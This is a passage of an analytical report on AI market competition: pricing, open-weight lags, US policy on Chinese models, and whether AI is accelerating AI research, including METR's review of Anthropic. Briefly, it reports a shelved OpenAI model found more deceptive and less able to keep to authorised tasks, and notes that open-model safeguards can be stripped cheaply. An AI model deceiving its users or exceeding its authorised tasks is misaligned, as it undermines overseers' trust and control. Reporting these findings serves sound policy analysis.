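OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% two weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits more efficient software, while Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Woolf doubts that anyone cuts a price by 80% without such pressure, and he points to OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, on which Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro at the old price. Both explanations can be right, since competition gave OpenAI a reason to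 pass on the savings from more efficient software instead of keeping them.

Kimi K3 wasn't the only cause of the price competition. On 15 July, the day before Moonshot announced K3, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a 75% price cut to win back business from Claude and cheap Chinese models. Google then launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price, and Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% price increase for Claude Sonnet 5.

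List prices for the top models didn't fall. Claude Fable 5.1 cost the same $50 per million tokens of output as Fable 5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at that price two days later. But with Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the charge for rereading earlier parts of a conversation by 75%. Agents reread constantly, and Woolf estimates that the cut made coding with the model 70% to 75% cheaper. Rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI explains the cut at least as well as open weights do. Open models have the clearest influence on small and mid-priced closed models, whose customers have a free substitute of similar quality.

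Open developers don't always undercut closed ones. According to Huxiu, Kimi K3 costs more than 3.5 times as much as its predecessor. DeepSeek announced that it would soon raise prices too. After OpenAI cut its prices, Terra was cheaper than Kimi K3. A closed developer with efficient software and plenty of chips can undercut an open model if it has to.

### Why buyers still pay for the best model

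Suppose an open model completes a task 80% of the time for $1, and a closed model completes it 90% of the time. If each failure costs $100 of an engineer's time, the closed model saves $10 a task on average, so it is worth up to $11 a task. If each failure costs only $1, the closed model is worth at most $1.10. Buyers therefore have good reason to pay for the best model when the work is difficult and mistakes are expensive, and to use a cheap one for routine jobs such as sorting customers' messages.

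Many companies now split work between cheaper and more expensive models. Cursor estimated that building a web browser from scratch would cost just over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone, but $1,339 if its own Composer model shared the job with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Cursor sells Composer, so it had an interest in the result. Anthropic's model still did the part of the job where a better model was worth its price. Lambert expects small open models to take over more of the repetitive work, because they can be ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper, while closed models lead on work that keeps presenting new problems.

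### What governments have done

The United States hasn't banned private companies from using Chinese open-weight models. By mid-October, it also hadn't put any developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

Federal agencies face stricter rules. In July the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, but disclosed the order only in October. The order also covers other companies' products that contain DeepSeek's models, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The No Adversarial AI Act, which Congress hasn't passed, would extend the ban to all models from countries that Washington classes as foreign adversaries, according to the Select Committee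 on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

The House committees want to go further and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an American open-weight initiative, because they found no American alternative competitive on both price and performance. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

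Technology companies worry that such rules will restrict open models in general. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to proposed federal purchasing terms that might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

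The safety objection is that developers can't withdraw a model once they have published it. The House committees say that anyone can strip out its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in hacking. But five months is close to six, and Epoch AI's later estimate was six to seven months. A lag of that length isn't safe if defenders need longer to repair their software. The committees also cite reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks in the autumn.

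Lambert replies that a ban on strong open models can't work. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of users, so another country would release one anyway, and it would reach America with less oversight. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but thinks export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. Lambert's argument is strong against a ban by one country but weaker against delaying the release of a particularly dangerous model, since even a few months would give defenders time to prepare.

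A ban on Chinese models would also weaken competition in America, even if criminals ignored it. By Raschka's estimates, the best American open-weight model is about twice as far behind the best closed models as the best Chinese one is, so closed developers could charge more to companies that obeyed the ban.

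## AI that speeds up AI research

Open weights let a follower sell a model close to the one the leader had a few months ago. But the leader can use its newest model in its own research before anyone outside has seen it. If that model speeds up work on the next one, and the next one does even more of the research, a lead of a few months could turn into one that nobody closes. In the extreme form of this loop, called recursive self-improvement, an AI designs and trains its own successor.

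### How the loop works

To improve a model, researchers think of ideas, write code to test them, run experiments and interpret the results. AI has taken over most of the coding. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from under 10% before February 2025, according to 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese article about a report by Anthropic. The report, *When AI builds itself*, states that each engineer ships eight times as much code as the 2021–2025 average.

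AI has begun to do other parts of the work. On one AI safety problem, Claude agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. But that problem had a clear score. People still choose the problems, judge whether a result can be trusted and decide when to abandon an approach.

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. Thomas Kwa, who works at the independent evaluator METR, points out that other work can limit how much code a team produces. If engineers spend half their time writing code and half on tasks that AI can't speed up, even instant coding would only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means either that AI has also sped up the other tasks or that much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

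Whether the loop can run away on a fixed number of chips depends on how quickly good ideas run out. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought measure this with a number, r. Each time the total amount of research done so far doubles, AI software becomes more efficient by r doublings. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the speed of that research. Each doubling then takes

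2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months and r is 2, the next takes about four months and the one after that three, so progress explodes. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months. If r is 0.5, the second doubling takes a year and the third two years, and the loop fizzles out. Eth and Davidson think r could well be above 1, though their evidence leaves a wide range.

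### The catch-up equation with faster research

In the catch-up equation, the gap between leader and follower settles at (g_L − g_F) / s, where g_L and g_F are the points each gains per year from its own work, and s is the share of the gap the follower closes each year by learning from the leader. AI that speeds up research can raise g_L, g_F or both.

| | Leader's own progress (g_L) | Follower's own progress (g_F) | s | Gap settles at | Time lag |
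|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 14 | 8 | 0.75 | 8 points | 7 months |
| Both double their speed | 28 | 16 | 0.75 | 16 points | 7 months |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 28 | 8 | 0.75 | 27 points | 11 months |
| Both double, and the leader becomes more secretive | 28 | 16 | 0.5 | 24 points | 10 months |

If both developers double their speed, the follower ends up twice as far behind in points but no further behind in months. The gap takes time to reach its new level. A year after the change, the gap would be about 12 points if both had sped up and 18 if only the leader had.

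Dividing the gap in points by the leader's speed gives the time lag in years, (1 − g_F / g_L) / s, which is at most 1 / s. With s at 0.75, the lag can't exceed 16 months however fast the leader becomes, although the gap in points has no such limit.

A single speed-up, however large, only moves the gap to a new level. For the gap to grow without limit, the leader's speed advantage has to keep rising faster than spillovers do. If g_L − g_F doubled every year but s doubled too, the gap would keep settling at the same level. Spillovers could well rise, because a follower's AI agents can also read papers, probe a rival's new model and try many ways of reproducing it.

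### Why a lead might run away

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Could a company overpower nations?*, an essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that once AI speeds up research enormously, a few months' lead will amount to a much larger difference in ability than it does now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. But Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead when AI matches human researchers would soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

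Her argument works even if the leader never accelerates more than its rivals. Suppose the leader is always two months ahead, and the whole field's pace starts at 28 points a year and doubles every six months. The lead is about 4 points at first, about 17 after a year and about 67 after two years, which is more than the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2.

Yet in this example a rival is still only two months behind the leader, which is a poor basis for monopoly prices. Cotra worries more about the power a large lead in ability would give a company. Police and the armed forces might come to rely entirely on its AI, or the company might keep the AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten the American military. A runaway lead in points could therefore be politically dangerous long before it gave anyone lasting market power.

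Cotra thinks superintelligence could come soon. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that it would arrive within a year if the recent acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the evidence in much the same way. He quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's own figures and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027.

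### Experiments need chips

AI can think of more ideas than anyone has the compute to test, which limits how much it can speed up research. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. Cotra calculates that if methods supply between half and two-thirds of progress and training runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.

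Better methods in turn need both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments stays the same, progress in methods rises only with the square root of the researchers' work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates researchers would need to get four to nine times as much done to double overall progress. Ideas have also become harder to find since the speed-up began, so she raises her guess to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain from internal models at about twelvefold, which on these figures would only roughly double overall progress.

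A related formula appears in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, who takes it from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress in software ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Ten times the labour on the same chips makes progress 3.5 times as fast. Ten times of both makes it ten times as fast.

The second calculation is the worrying one for followers. AI systems that do research need chips, just as experiments do. If AI did nearly all the work, a follower with the leader's model but a tenth of its compute would have a tenth of the labour and a tenth of the experiments. By this formula, its own software research would run at a tenth of the leader's speed. In the most extreme of three futures that Anthropic describes, AI builds its successor unaided and compute alone determines the pace of progress. A chip shortage would slow this feedback loop for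 everyone, but far more for followers. The company with the most chips might therefore win, even if another company had the best model at the start, which is why Google's position matters so much.

### Ideas get harder to find

Each improvement in methods uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work. A developer that doubles its pace uses up the easy ideas twice as fast. Cotra notes that it needs more and more help from AI to keep up the new pace, because it can't hire people much faster than before.

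This slows the leader first. Followers are still working on problems that somebody has already solved, and they often know roughly what the solution looks like. If r is well below 1, the leader's research slows while followers are still making improvements the leader has already made, and the gap narrows.

Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic. That is evidence against an early slowdown, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR could look for them.

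### Starting from the leader's model

Parker Whitfill has raised a different objection to the runaway argument. If OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then sells access to GPT-8, a follower can use it to build its own equivalent of GPT-9 without having paid for the earlier steps. On this view, the loop helps anyone who can rent the best model, so a leader that sells its model also speeds up its competitors' research.

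The objection is strong as long as leaders sell their best models promptly and can't control what customers do with them. Both conditions are weakening. Anthropic's staff probably had Fable 5's capabilities 105 days before the public did, and the company has tried to limit how much Fable helps people who ask about building advanced AI. A leader can also charge so much, or ration use so tightly, that no rival could run thousands of copies at once. A rival that rents AI researchers also still needs its own supply of chips for their experiments.

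In the table, the gap is 16 points if rivals have access to the leader's model and 27 if they don't. Cotra proposes a law that would push towards the smaller figure. It would require AI companies to sell anyone the models they use internally, and a third party would check that they comply. She admits that keeping several companies level conflicts with safety, because a tighter race leaves less time for careful work. Her proposal would also force a company to sell a model good at hacking as soon as its own staff began to use it.

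### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR, which examined Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

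Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main public measurement, which uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thinks that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

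Mowshowitz notes that the unreleased models raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In his view, they also rule out the argument that Mythos was a single jump and the pace has otherwise stayed the same, which someone could make from released models alone. Public scores now also suggest a faster pace. Anthropic's best public model went from 162 on Epoch AI's scale in June to 174 in November, or about 28 points a year, double the earlier trend. The pace is about 21 points a year if measured from the limited release of Mythos Preview in April. Either figure could easily be off by several points, because each depends on only two scores.

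METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Tadepalli objects that METR gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, their experiments become more valuable, which gives Anthropic good reason to buy proportionally more compute for experiments. Once he counts that extra compute as a separate cause, AI's share falls below half. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments have a separate budget. The split matters to rivals because any developer with a good coding agent can copy AI's contribution, while matching the extra experiments takes a great deal of money and chips.

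Anthropic redacted evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, to avoid helping rivals. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The doubling is therefore a well-placed outside group's judgment that no one else can check.

Judging by the redactions, Anthropic believes it knows things about speeding up research that its rivals don't. If it is right, it is both raising its own speed and reducing spillovers, as in the last row of the table.

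### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

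At the start of November, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had done so. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Cotra thinks METR's measurements alone were enough.

Anthropic's statement is an expectation, which is weaker evidence than a measurement, and the company was about to sell shares to investors who would value a speedup. But a false statement in a prospectus can be very expensive, and meeting the threshold exposes the company to more scrutiny. The statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic believes in the loop, but it isn't evidence about whether OpenAI or Google is getting the same benefit.

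### Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind gave the clearest contrary evidence. In October 2026 it found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

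But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in Google's recent gains, according to The News International. The speed-up may have arrived between October and November, or he may have been speaking more loosely than the October report, which rested on measurements. Google still took first place in a major ranking in the same month that it reported no speed-up. In the autumn of 2026, a company with enough chips could evidently take the lead without much help from AI that speeds up AI research.

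OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of the company's models after pretraining, which measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct next piece of code a typical probability of 40%, and the recent model 47%. By the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much compute with unchanged methods. They fitted the law to other kinds of text, so the estimate is rough.

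*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

The sevenfold figure isn't comparable with METR's factor of two for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity leaves out everything after pretraining, including the reasoning that drove most of OpenAI's progress before 2026. The new pace therefore looks extreme partly because the old one was so slow by this measure. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount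 of text.

The figures also don't show the cause, since more compute, better data or methods found with AI's help could each make a base model better at prediction. Pachocki thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that the largest effects he hopes for haven't arrived yet. He published the figures even though they help competitors judge OpenAI's position. Rivals can learn from them how well OpenAI's models predict text, but not how to match them. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress.

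In a September interview with Lambert, Jean-Stanislas Denain, then at Epoch AI, was most struck by OpenAI's finding that its researchers' spending on the coding agent Codex was doubling every month. He thought this suggested that they found the agent valuable, but wasn't strong evidence of an explosion within six months. He also suspected that some of the growth came from researchers switching to Codex from ChatGPT, whose use OpenAI may not have counted.

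### If the leaders speed up together

Frontier AI progress has sped up sharply once before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the increase at about 90% and dates it to April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. OpenAI invented the new method and took its largest lead in years, but other developers reproduced it within months and then improved just as quickly. This matches the second row of the table, where both developers speed up, and no developer ran away with the lead.

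A method that rivals can copy once is somewhat different from a loop in which each model improves the next. So far, though, the leaders' scores look much as they did after 2024. In November, OpenAI's best model was level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's scale, and Google's newest model was four points behind Fable on Artificial Analysis' index. If Anthropic is accelerating, OpenAI and Google seem to be keeping up somehow.

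Chinese developers have also stayed closer to the leaders than one would expect if only the leaders had sped up. If the American pace had doubled in October 2025 while China's stayed the same, the gap should have grown from 8 points to about 16 by July 2026. Kimi K3 was 5 points behind the best public model that month. This comparison isn't decisive, because the speed-up may have been gradual and Anthropic's unreleased models were probably further ahead. But it suggests that either the followers were speeding up too or copying had become easier.

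One leader could still gain more than the others. Anthropic makes the coding agent that businesses have preferred for most of 2026, and its own researchers use better versions before anyone else. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, and that more revenue would pay for more compute and keep the loop going. Anthropic's growth has since slowed to 47% in the third quarter, or less than fivefold a year, and OpenAI grew slightly faster that quarter.

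Google has its own chips and a profitable business to pay for them, and it would benefit most if experiments become what limits AI research. Different companies are strong in coding agents and in chips, and there is no clear single winner in the measurements so far.

Three leading companies that can all afford enormous numbers of AI researchers can double their speed together, while a follower that can't afford them falls towards the 27-point gap. AI that speeds up AI research may therefore separate the leading group from the rest more than it separates the leaders from one another.

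### Models kept inside the company

A developer that stops selling its newest model but keeps using it internally gains an advantage over its rivals. They can't rent the model, test it or train their own models on its outputs (distillation), and they may not even learn that some of its capabilities are possible. The developer's true lead can grow even if the gap between public models stays the same.

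Anthropic has now partly done this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He gave safety as the reason, but the effect on competitors doesn't depend on the motive. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which slightly limits its private head start. If the rule had applied to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers could have used that level of ability for 91 days before the public got it, instead of 105.

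Both Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back before. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) lists the cynical explanations people gave in August: the companies wanted to shut out rivals, wanted to cut their spending before selling shares, or lacked the chips to serve everyone. He also takes seriously the possibility that the companies were frightened by what they saw. A developer that lacks the chips to serve more customers loses little by keeping its best model for itself. If it had enough chips, a long pause in releases would eventually reduce the money available for research.

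### What a pause gives to followers

A developer that delays training gives up some of its lead. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. At 28 points a year, a company that made no progress for six weeks would lose about 3 points, or a fifth of a 16-point gap.

But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its results will go into the delayed model. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, models the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If the effect on Anthropic's general progress is similar, followers gain about 0.2 points, too little for any test to detect.

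The delay could matter more between the leaders, who are so close that six weeks might decide who is ahead. OpenAI's experience suggests that a leading developer can withstand such a delay. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Google took first place on Artificial Analysis' index that October, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the shelved model would have prevented this. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and was level with Anthropic again on Epoch AI's scale.

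Leaders worry less about losing ground if they all slow down together. Pachocki suggests log-perplexity as a common measure for such an agreement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes that developers will agree on shared limits. An agreement among the leaders would largely preserve their order, but it would give any follower that didn't join time to catch up. If the leaders cut their pace from 28 points a year to 14 while a follower kept gaining 16 through its own work, the follower would catch up and pass them. If the follower's speed depended on renting the leaders' models and fell back to 8, the gap would settle at 8 points again. How much of their lead the leaders would lose therefore depends on how much the followers' progress relies on the leaders' models.
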